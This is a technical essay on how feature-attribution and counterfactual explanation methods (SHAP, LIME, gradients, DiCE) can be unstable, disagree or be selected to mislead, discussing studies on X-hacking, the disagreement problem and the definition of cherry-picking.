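Kernel SHAP builds its artificial rows by taking the features in a set $S$ from the applicant $x$ and the rest from a reference person $r$. The step $q$ changes only the age column, and does so in the same way whoever the age came from. Banding the combined row therefore gives the same result as banding both people first and then combining them:

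$$q(x_S, r_{\bar S}) = \bigl(q(x)_S,\; q(r)_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[f(q(x_S, r_{\bar S}))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[f(q(x)_S,\; q(r)_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The left side of the second line is the value of $S$ when the banding step is part of the model. The right side is the value of $S$ for the original model, with a banded applicant and banded reference data. The two sides are equal for every $S$, so the SHAP scores are equal too. Patel checked this for 12 people under two kinds of banding and found a difference of exactly zero.

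Ann's score reflects both the change in her age, from 30 to 40, and the change in the reference average, from 40 to 42.5. An experiment of this design cannot separate SHAP's response to the encoding from the model's response to a new input, because they are the same calculation.

The equivalence fails for LIME, which draws artificial ages in years and fits a straight line to $q$ over those years. The model behind $q$ receives only age bands, so $q$ changes with age in steps.

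### Banding compared with a rerun

Patel tested how banding age affects explanations, using the UCI Adult dataset and a fixed random forest of 200 trees. Patel divided age into 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or at quantiles, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. Patel then compared the effect with a noise floor, measured by rerunning each explanation method on the original ages.

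Predictions for the same 120 people were explained under every condition, with three runs of Kernel SHAP and five of LIME. Including extra checks, there were 3,240 SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations. The table gives the median change in age's score as a multiple of the noise floor.

| Age bands | SHAP change ÷ noise floor | LIME change ÷ noise floor | SHAP rank correlation with original | People whose predicted class changed |
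|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 0.8% |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.2 | 0.993 | 1.7% |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 3.3% |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.8% |

SHAP exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions and LIME in only two, both with three bands. Without the floor, a reader could have assumed that two ordinary runs would reveal an effect of banding on LIME in every condition. Banding may still have affected LIME where the ratio was below 1, because the original and banded explanations shared a seed, which cancelled out much of the noise, whereas the floor compares different seeds.

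The largest SHAP change was 59 times the floor, but only about two percentage points of predicted probability. With ten quantile bands, the change was detectable but less than a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters to anyone reading the explanation.

The floor also depends on what the reruns vary and how much computation they use. Patel's SHAP reruns drew new subsets of features but apparently kept the same 40 reference rows. Redrawing those rows would probably raise the floor, perhaps above the smallest changes. For LIME, using 20,000 artificial rows instead of 5,000 would roughly halve the floor and so roughly double the LIME ratios in the table, putting LIME above its floor in four conditions rather than two.

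Checks on the model's predictions would have revealed little of this. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks people (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was 0.914 with the original ages and at least 0.909 with banded ages. Yet for 45 to 94 per cent of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's score for age changed by a larger amount than in 95 per cent of the rerun comparisons.

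### Why SHAP moved more than LIME

Patel offers three possible explanations for the difference between SHAP and LIME but can't determine which apply. The first is that SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the person's output and the average, so a change in output has to appear in some feature's score, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant of its linear fit. The second is that LIME's line may average over the steps of the staircase. The third is that LIME's noise may hide a real effect of similar size.

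A simple model suggests that averaging over the steps can account for a large gap by itself. Let the output equal age, let ages be evenly spread over 60 years, and divide them into $k$ equal bands. If LIME weights all ages equally, the slope of its fitted line falls from 1 to

$$1 - \frac{1}{k^2}$$

which is 0.89 for three bands and 0.99 for ten. SHAP's score for a person changes by the distance from that person's age to the middle of the band. This can be as much as 10 years with three bands and 3 years with ten, so someone near a boundary can get a very different SHAP score while LIME's slope hardly moves.

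LIME's apparent stability here comes from averaging over a wide range of ages, so a user who wanted to know how the model treats one person couldn't rely on it. Patel proposes narrowing the kernel until the neighbourhood is smaller than an age band. If averaging is the cause, banding should then affect LIME's explanation.

### Why rankings moved in one study but barely in the other

In Patel's experiment, the original and banded explanations had a median top-3 overlap of 1 in every condition, for both methods. The lowest median rank correlation was 0.979, the value that three swaps between neighbouring features would produce in a list of 12. By contrast, Hwang and colleagues found that age's rank could change by 20 places.

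Hwang and colleagues must have ranked one-hot columns for ACS Income, because a feature cannot move 20 places in a list of eight. *Retiring Adult* lists ten features for this task. Leaving out occupation and place of birth would give eight, five of them categorical, as Hwang and colleagues describe. One-hot encoding would turn the eight features into about 40 columns, 18 of them for a person's relationship to the head of the household. Many columns probably have scores close to zero, so a small change in age's score could move it past many of them. Patel kept each categorical feature whole, and age could move by at most 11 places.

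The two studies also report different statistics. The shift of twenty places is an extreme from a dataset of 46,144 people, while Patel's figures are medians for 120 people. With a median top-3 overlap of 1, the top three features may still have changed for some people. In Patel's data, age moved by at least one place for 80 per cent of people under SHAP with three equal-width bands.

The datasets and models differ too, and most of the ranking results from Hwang and colleagues involve retraining. Patel tested retraining separately by training a second forest on banded ages and explaining its outputs for 60 people. The new forest was almost as accurate as the first, with an AUC of 0.913, but SHAP's score for age changed about twice as much as it had when Patel used five bands with the original forest.

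## Models with the same predictions and different explanations

Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, from the application form ($x_1$) and from the tax office ($x_2$), and the two figures match for everyone in its data. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ then give the same output for every applicant, so no test on the bank's data can distinguish them. SHAP with independent filling can distinguish them because it also runs the models on invented applicants whose two incomes differ.

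The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for an applicant with an income of 3 and reference data with a mean income of 1. It includes a third model, $h = 10x_1 - 9x_2$, which also outputs the income whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal.

| Method | $f = x_1$ | $g = x_2$ | $h = 10x_1 - 9x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 10 and −9 |
| SHAP, independent filling | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 20 and −18 |
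| SHAP, conditional filling | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The SHAP scores always add up to 2, but with independent filling, the predictions on the bank's data don't determine how that total splits between the two features. Every model of the form $ax_1 + (1-a)x_2$ makes the same predictions on that data, but its scores are $2a$ and $2(1-a)$, which depend on $a$. LIME also draws features independently, so it has the same problem.

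The differences between the models can matter in practice. If an applicant overstates their income on the form, $f$ gives a higher output and $g$ doesn't, so the bank would want to know which model it has. The output of $h$ is harder to trust, because nothing in the bank's data could have confirmed or corrected the 21 it gives for someone with 3 on the form and 1 at the tax office.

### Trained models that agree on most cases

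Ordinary training produces such differences too. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a patient who received the same prediction from both. Bordt and colleagues attribute this partly to SHAP querying the models on inputs outside the data distribution, where two equally accurate models can behave quite differently.

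The comparison covers explanations for individual patients, so it doesn't show how often models with the same predictions get different explanations. Two models can also predict the same class for a patient but give different scores. SHAP explains the scores, so some of the disagreement between explanations may have nothing to do with off-data queries.

Very different models can also have similar explanations. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96 per cent accuracy, then retrained it on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking explanation is weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

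Counterfactual explanations depend on the model in the same way. For a typical applicant in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. On the breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

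*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that classifiers built on different measures of distance between data points can perform similarly and still have explanations that aren't interchangeable. These differences arose without anyone searching for them, but a party could also search many such models for a convenient explanation.

### Slopes that change between data points

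Gradients don't need off-data queries to run into this problem. Take the model $2x$ and add a small ripple:

$$f(x) = 2x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 2 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the slope now ranges from −8 to 12, and it swings from one extreme to the other when $x$ moves by about 0.003. An analyst who used the gradient to explain the model's output at two nearly identical inputs could report opposite effects, and each report would be correct about the slope at its input.

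Integrated Gradients is almost unaffected, because with one feature its score equals the difference between two outputs, which the ripple changes by at most 0.02. SmoothGrad removes the ripple if the noise is wide enough. Averaging over noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's part of the slope by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. This leaves up to 6.1 of the original 10 at $\sigma = 0.001$ and up to 0.11 at $\sigma = 0.003$.

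Real image classifiers have slopes that change almost as abruptly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that small changes to an image can produce a different heatmap, or move the heatmap's focus to a region chosen in advance. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues changed 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, making each photograph's whole heatmap resemble that of a chosen, unrelated photograph. A person would hardly notice the changes to the photographs. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

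Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get the same output from the network form a surface, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way while the output stays constant. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, $d(p, p_0)$ the distance between two images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the strongest curvature nearby. Then

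$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0) \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $C$ depends on the network's weights and $\beta$ is a measure of how sharp its kinks are. The bound also requires that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero in the region.

On a circle, for example, the curvature is 1 divided by the radius, so a step of 0.01 changes $n$ by at most 0.01 when the radius is 1. When the radius is 0.01, the bound for the same step is 1, which would allow $n$ to turn by 60 degrees.

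The kinks come from a function called ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which many networks apply to every internal value. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$, so the curvature there has no upper limit and the bound is useless. Dombrowski and colleagues replace it with a rounded version called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

When $z$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of ReLU changes by 1. The slope of softplus changes by only 0.05 with $\beta = 1$, but by almost 1 with $\beta = 100$.

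The bank or hospital can keep its original network for making decisions and use the rounded copy only for explaining them. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of around 1. Lowering $\beta$ restored the original heatmaps of the altered photographs, and so did SmoothGrad with enough noise. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent for a network with one layer, and found that they give similar-looking heatmaps for deeper networks. Softplus needs one forward and backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. They also found that a smoothed explanation is much harder to manipulate than an unsmoothed one, even for someone who knows about the smoothing.

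After smoothing, the explanation describes a different network from the original. At $z = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, softplus differs from ReLU by 0.69, and such differences can add up over many layers. The parameter $\beta$ is another setting that changes what the explanation measures, much like the noise level in SmoothGrad.

These experiments date from 2019 and used older networks such as VGG-16 and AlexNet, but later work has not solved the problem. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey describe it as well documented that deliberate changes can produce arbitrary attributions with a negligible effect on the prediction. A catalogue of tests from DFKI, a German AI research centre, covers small changes to a model's weights, which can also alter explanations while predictions stay nearly constant. According to the catalogue, some sensitivity to the weights is necessary, since an explanation that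 ignored them couldn't be about the model.

### Why a score may not describe nearby inputs

Integrated Gradients handled the ripple well because it compares the input with a distant baseline, but this is a weakness for someone who wants to know what a small change would do. Suppose two models take a single feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ above that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method whose scores sum to the difference between these outputs gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But if $x$ increases slightly from 1, A's output rises and B's falls.

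*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference in output, as in the example. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

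The theorem imagines a user who looks only at the attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near an input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". It needs two further conditions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval around the input, and some of the baseline or reference data lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
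- The possible models include ones that match either description inside that range and consist of a few linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models don't.

Under these conditions, every rule for making the decision satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user correctly picks the second description, taken over all models that fit it. Specificity is the corresponding probability for the first description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which meets the limit exactly, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to be more accurate than guessing. As in the example with A and B, the proof takes any local behaviour and any score and constructs a model that has both.

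This theorem applies to SHAP because SHAP satisfies both of its requirements. Summaries of the theorem are often imprecise. Sarpong and Commey, for example, incorrectly describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

The gradient is not complete, so this limitation does not apply to it. It describes the model correctly for a small enough change, though how small depends on the model. For the ripple, the change would have to be well under 0.003.

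The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule that worked for nearly every network people train would still fail if it were wrong for one model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at average performance, starting with the models $ax^n - x$ at the input $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of these models if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1.

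That range holds only for some baselines. When $n = 2$ and the baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the score is $0.36a - 1$ and the true slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31 per cent of the time. If the baseline is always 0.8, the average of $x^2$ is the same, but the score becomes $0.36a - 0.2$ and its sign is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. The proposition seems to need a baseline centred on zero. With that correction it fits the general argument better, since the model's behaviour has less room to change between the input and a baseline close to it.

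The experiments with trained networks are more persuasive. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, and explained 20 examples per network. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would increase the output, and at identifying the features to which the output was sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables. On images every method was comparable to guessing, although the test treated each pixel as a feature and few people interpret heatmaps pixel by pixel.

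People do use scores in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For a loan applicant who wonders whether €1,000 more income would help, rerunning the model with the higher income is more useful than the SHAP score for income.

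### Explanations that rely only on real data

Explanation methods that query a model on inputs unlike the real data can also be deceived. Researchers have built models that base their decisions only on race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP mostly attribute those decisions to irrelevant features. Three kinds of response to this problem try to avoid such queries.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose AXE, a way to check explanations, in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) For each person, AXE takes the features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the people in the real data who are most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for that person from its outputs for these neighbours. The more often these predictions are right, the better the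 explanation's score.

The researchers tested AXE on ten deceptive models, using data on credit and criminal justice. For each model, they wrote some explanations that named the sensitive feature as most important and others that named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1 and the decoy explanations between 0.68 and 0.77. Two older measures alter the features and track how much the output changes, so they too depend on querying the model with inputs unlike the data. One scored a decoy explanation higher than the correct one, or failed to distinguish the two, for three of the ten models, and the other did so for seven.

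All ten models used the same known kind of deception, and each relied on a single feature. Neighbours with the same value for that feature almost always get the same output, so the test is about as easy as it could be. A model that combined race with a dozen other features would be a harder case.

AXE also can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that is closely correlated with it. In the example of the two incomes, an explanation that names $x_1$ gets the same score as one that names $x_2$, whether the model is $f$, $g$ or $h$. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to differ when two models work differently inside, but also to ignore what a model does away from the data. These two principles conflict for $f$ and $g$, and AXE follows the second. Their claim that AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute is therefore too strong when the data contains a close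 proxy for that attribute.

Several of the same researchers went on to propose an explanation method of their own. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, ask how much knowing a feature's value should change one's guess about the model's output. They collect the outputs the model has already given for real inputs and fit one simple model to all of them:

$$C(x) \approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Bigr)$$

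Here $C(x)$ is the output, $G$ is a constant, and $F$ is an S-shaped curve for yes-or-no decisions. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so the sum must give a reasonable prediction from any subset $J$ of the features. The score of feature $j$ is $f_j(x_j)$. The method never queries the original model again.

On ten deceptive models of the same kind, Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature as most important for 89.5 to 100 per cent of people, reaching 100 per cent on six of the models. LIME and SHAP did so for at most 5 per cent, except on one model where SHAP reached 35 per cent. Rule of Thumb is also faster. For a language model that predicts the outcome of court appeals, it took 1,160 seconds to fit and then less than a tenth of a millisecond per explanation, while SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation.

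The scores measure association, though. In the two-income example, Rule of Thumb receives the same data for $f$, $g$ and $h$, so it must return the same explanation for all three. If it hides each feature half the time and minimises squared error, both columns get a score of 1.33. The sum also misses effects that features have only in combination. If a model outputs yes when exactly one of two evenly split conditions holds, knowing either condition alone doesn't improve the prediction, so both get a score near zero even though together they determine the output.

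Rawal and colleagues also used the method to repeat an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation. Outsiders can't query Amazon's system, so The Markup trained a random forest to imitate it and explained the forest with SHAP. Rawal and colleagues trained four more models to imitate the system. All five models were right 69 to 72 per cent of the time, but they relied on different features. The table gives the share of importance that each model's own internal measure assigned to four of the seven features.

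| Feature | The Markup's forest | Forest with default settings | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own brand | 0.853 | 0.255 | 0.650 |
| Number of reviews | 0.055 | 0.246 | 0.042 |
| Sold by Amazon | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.177 |
| Random numbers | 0.010 | 0.233 | 0.027 |

SHAP ranked Amazon's own brand first for all five imitations, so The Markup's main finding held. The order of the other features changed, and Rawal and colleagues argue that Amazon could blame any such finding on the choice of imitation.

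Models with similar accuracy can make very different predictions. Two models that are each right 69 per cent of the time could disagree on as many as 62 per cent of cases. An auditor could also reasonably reject the default forest, because nearly a quarter of its importance went to a column of random numbers.

Rule of Thumb and the logistic regression in the table both rank "sold by Amazon" second, although the paper presents this ranking as a discovery that the imitations had hidden. Rule of Thumb also fits a model to the same listings, with settings such as the shape of each $f_j$ and the share of features to hide, so Amazon could raise much the same objection to it.

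The remaining reply is to keep SHAP but allow it only realistic queries. Conditional filling does this, and in the two-income table it gives 1 and 1 for every model. If the calculation is exact, the model's behaviour away from the data cannot affect the result. Rawal and colleagues object that the analyst must then estimate which combinations of features are realistic, or build a causal model of the data. Both are harder than training the classifier, and an error in the estimate lets unrealistic queries back in. Rawal and colleagues give no figures for how well either approach would work against the deceptive models.

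If everyone in one ethnic group lives in the same district, and nobody else does, a model that uses ethnicity and a model that uses the district make identical decisions about everyone in the data. Even a perfect estimate would not show which of the two a bank has, and an applicant may need to know. To find out without reading the model itself, someone must query it about a member of the group who lives elsewhere, and the data contain no such person.

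## Selecting an explanation after seeing the alternatives

An applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan usually gets one explanation, but the bank can generate many and look at them first. Suppose the bank would rather not name a certain feature. If each acceptable setting gives an explanation that omits the feature with probability $p$, and the settings are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ settings omits it is

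$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$ this is 88 per cent. So even if nine out of ten explanations include the feature, the bank could usually find one that doesn't.

Real settings tend to agree with each other, which lowers the figure. If the 20 settings fall into five groups of four, and the settings within each group always agree, the bank has only five independent chances and the probability drops to 41 per cent. Differences between applicants also lower it. Suppose that for half of them the feature is so dominant that no setting removes it, while for the other half each setting removes it with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the bank now succeeds with only 49 per cent of applicants. The bank's chances also depend on the data. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on one of their models, the top feature changed for most people in the Give Me Some Credit dataset but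 for few in German Credit.

### Searching models for a wanted explanation

A bank that hasn't yet committed to a model can also choose among models. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) define the term as deliberately searching for a model that gives a wanted explanation and is still accurate enough to defend. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes this search easy because it automatically tries combinations of data preparation, model type and model settings.

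They used 23 standard tabular datasets with binary outcomes. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and identified its most important feature by mean absolute SHAP value. Then they ran AutoML for an hour, optimizing only for accuracy, kept the models that were more accurate than the forest, and checked whether that feature had dropped out of the top three.

For about a third of the datasets, the hour produced no such model. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model had different top features from the default forest, so an analyst who reported one of those models' explanations would be giving the typical answer. The default forest is only a starting point, and nothing shows that its explanation was right.

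An analyst could also choose the direction of an effect by choosing the model. On a heart disease dataset, several models that were more accurate than the forest associated greater height with less disease. Other models, including the forest, showed the opposite relation or none.

A second kind of search rewarded models both for accuracy and for giving the chosen feature low SHAP scores. For 15 of the 23 datasets, it found a model within an hour that was at least as accurate as the forest and had the feature outside the top three. The median time was 47 seconds. Fourteen of these searches took less than six minutes, and the one on German Credit took 55. The search on the heart disease dataset took 24 seconds, although the undirected search had suggested that its top feature would be hard to displace. Comparing ordinary models may therefore not reveal how easily someone could deliberately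 displace a feature.

Sharma and colleagues also ran 12-hour searches on the four most important features of each dataset, 92 in all. They found no defensible model for 20 of these features, which they consider robust. But the paper defines "defensible" by accuracy, so the search may simply have failed to match the forest's accuracy. The other 72 don't all count as successes, because this experiment recorded how low each feature's importance could go but set no threshold for success. The 15 out of 23 is the clearest success rate in the paper.

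Feature attributions are easier to manipulate when the features in a dataset overlap. In simulations with two nearly identical features, models could shift the attribution from one to the other without losing accuracy, as with the two income columns. The noisier the features were, the less the attribution could shift. Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all features are independent, nobody can change the SHAP scores without changing the accuracy.

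Classifiers that make the same decisions can have different SHAP scores. Suppose two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct decision depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive. The outputs of the models $x_1$, $x_1 + 0.9x_2$ and $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ always have the same sign as $x_1$, so the models make the same decision about everyone. But for a person with $x_2 = 1$, the SHAP score of $x_2$ is 0 in the first model, 0.9 in the second and −0.9 in the third.

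### X-hacking and p-hacking

The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and reports only one that gives a statistically significant result. If there is no real effect and each of 20 independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the same formula gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one. In both practices, each choice can be defensible, and nobody has to intend to mislead. An analyst who tries a second model because the first gave an odd explanation, and stops once the result looks sensible, has also selected an explanation.

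A p-hacked finding usually fails when someone repeats the test on new data, because the effect isn't there. An X-hacked explanation, however, can describe its model correctly, in which case anyone who reruns the method on that model will get the same explanation. Statisticians can also correct for repeated testing if they know how many tests were run, for example by dividing the 5 per cent threshold by that number. There is no comparable correction for explanations, because there is no agreed rate at which a correct analysis should produce a misleading explanation.

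Sharma and colleagues propose two checks. A reviewer who has the raw data could run a separate AutoML search and draw a histogram of the explanations from plausible models. A reported explanation far in the tail would suggest that the analyst selected it. The reviewer could also compare the analyst's code with the written description and with normal practice in the field.

The histogram would not reveal selection when most of the accurate models already give the answer the analyst wants. It would also make some honest analysts look suspicious, since one in twenty will land in the outer 5 per cent by chance. The result also depends on which models the reviewer considers plausible. The paper shows that X-hacking is possible but presents no evidence that anyone has used it in practice.

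### Choosing between methods that disagree

Someone who can't change the model can still switch explanation methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

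Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably, so sampling noise explains little of what they found. One of their datasets, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning one method's ranking of the features was partly the reverse of the other's.

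Methods that measure similar things agreed best. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This makes sense because the first pair returns slopes, while the second multiplies a slope by a difference in the feature's value. For a linear model and an all-zero baseline, the methods within each pair would agree exactly.

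Some of the other figures need a comparison with chance. On COMPAS, the average overlap between the top five features was fairly high, but two random lists of five from seven features would share 71 per cent of their entries on average. On news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for less than 10 per cent of the top 11 words. This agreement is low, but random rankings of an article's roughly 44 words would match in only 2 per cent of positions.

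For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same superpixels. This fits Pihlgren and Främling's finding that the formula matters little once the segments are fixed and there are enough samples. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

To find out how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, five pairs of explanations picked for their strong disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and the gradient times the input 7 per cent. They gave three main kinds of reason:

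- the method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33 per cent)
- the explanation matched their intuition better (32 per cent)
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent)

An analyst could turn the first and third reasons into a rule before seeing any explanation, but can only apply intuition afterwards. Intuition is unreliable for detecting discrimination, because someone who expects a model to be fair will tend to prefer the explanation that gives race the least weight.

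Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as how faithful each explanation is to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent used ad hoc rules or didn't know what to do, represents 12 people. The researchers recruited through groups that specialise in explainable machine learning, so the results may not apply to ordinary analysts.

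*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more, with the developer controlling how much. This may spare users some confusion, but if the model's owner can set the level of agreement, two matching explanations are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

### More than a hundred valid counterfactuals

Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for selection. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) point out in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* that every valid counterfactual is correct but names only a few features, whereas an attribution usually gives every feature a score. Because a counterfactual leaves out nearly all features, readers are unlikely to notice when gender is one of them.

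Bordt and colleagues applied DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, to a boosted-tree model and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit data. A number that high isn't surprising, because the 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination allows many values.

The choice among them depends on what counts as a small change. The loan applicant who was 20 points short could have received any of the following answers, all correct for the same model. "Scaled" means each change is divided by that feature's median absolute deviation.

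| Distance to minimise | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Sum of scaled changes | Earn €10,000 more |
| The same, but income changes count double | Owe about €6,700 less |
| Euclidean distance of scaled changes | Earn €6,200 more, owe €1,500 less and stay seven months longer in the job |
| Sum of unscaled changes, with money in thousands | Stay four years longer in the job |

The second row could reflect a sensible view that income is hard to raise. The third row differs from the first because Euclidean distance squares the changes, so one large change counts more than several small ones. A bank could defend each of these distances without mentioning that it had seen the answers before choosing.

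Changing the random seed can also change the explanation. DiCE's random version replaces one of the applicant's features with a value from another person in the training data. If that doesn't change the decision, it tries two features, then three, and so on, and returns the first counterfactual that works. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten algorithms on 22 datasets. According to Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, that study shows that several algorithms give different results when rerun with the same model, input and settings.

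Brughmans and colleagues measured disagreement on a much larger scale, with 40 datasets, two models and 12 explanation methods, ten of them counterfactual. From more than 192,000 explanations, they conclude that a provider who can choose among several counterfactuals can both exclude a given feature from the explanation and include one. The level of disagreement depended mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm.

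Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with one rejected applicant from the Australian Credit dataset. One algorithm's counterfactual changes only the entry for a bank account, and another's changes only the entry for other investments. The researchers write that a provider could include any of the 14 features by switching algorithms. This is true only because one program, the What-If Tool, returned a counterfactual that changes all 14. Without it, four features, including sex, never appear. For this applicant, it would have been much easier to hide a feature than to find a short explanation that named it.

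Having several explanations can also help the applicant, since the smallest change isn't always the most useful one, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* already noted. The provider has power because it can show one explanation and withhold the rest.

### Motives other than hiding discrimination

Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to influence an explanation without changing the model or the data. A provider can switch methods, change a method's settings or implementation, or choose among the explanations that a randomized method produces. They think switching methods from one person to the next is the most likely of the three to attract attention, because a chart of scores looks different from a counterfactual.

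The best-known motive is to make an unfair model look fair. They describe several others:

- A car manufacturer could choose an explanation that blames an accident on the driver.
- A campaigner could present a model of how well immigrants integrate as if language skills were what mattered, and leave out the role of government support.
- A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate to learn Python and show an advertisement for a Python course.
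- A lender could pick the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate.

Providers could also discriminate through the explanations alone. A bank with a fair model might tell applicants it favors to request a slightly smaller loan, and tell the others to double their income. This selection should be easier to detect than most, because an auditor can compare the average size of the suggested changes between groups. The auditor would still have to allow for the possibility that one group started further from approval.

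These are all scenarios, not documented cases. Some providers might even choose an explanation with good intentions, for instance to avoid repeating a stereotype, but Goethals and colleagues doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

### When a selection counts as cherry-picking

Choosing one counterfactual out of a hundred can't be wrong in itself, since the bank has to send something. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore define cherry-picking relative to a *specification*, the full statement of how the provider produces an explanation: the models, data and methods, and the rule for choosing among the candidates. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of methods, with each random seed counted as a separate method. The candidates for a person $x$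 are

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

The rule ranks the possible explanations, and it must include a way to break ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1. The definition assumes that the specification is reasonable and that the provider fixed it without looking at the results.

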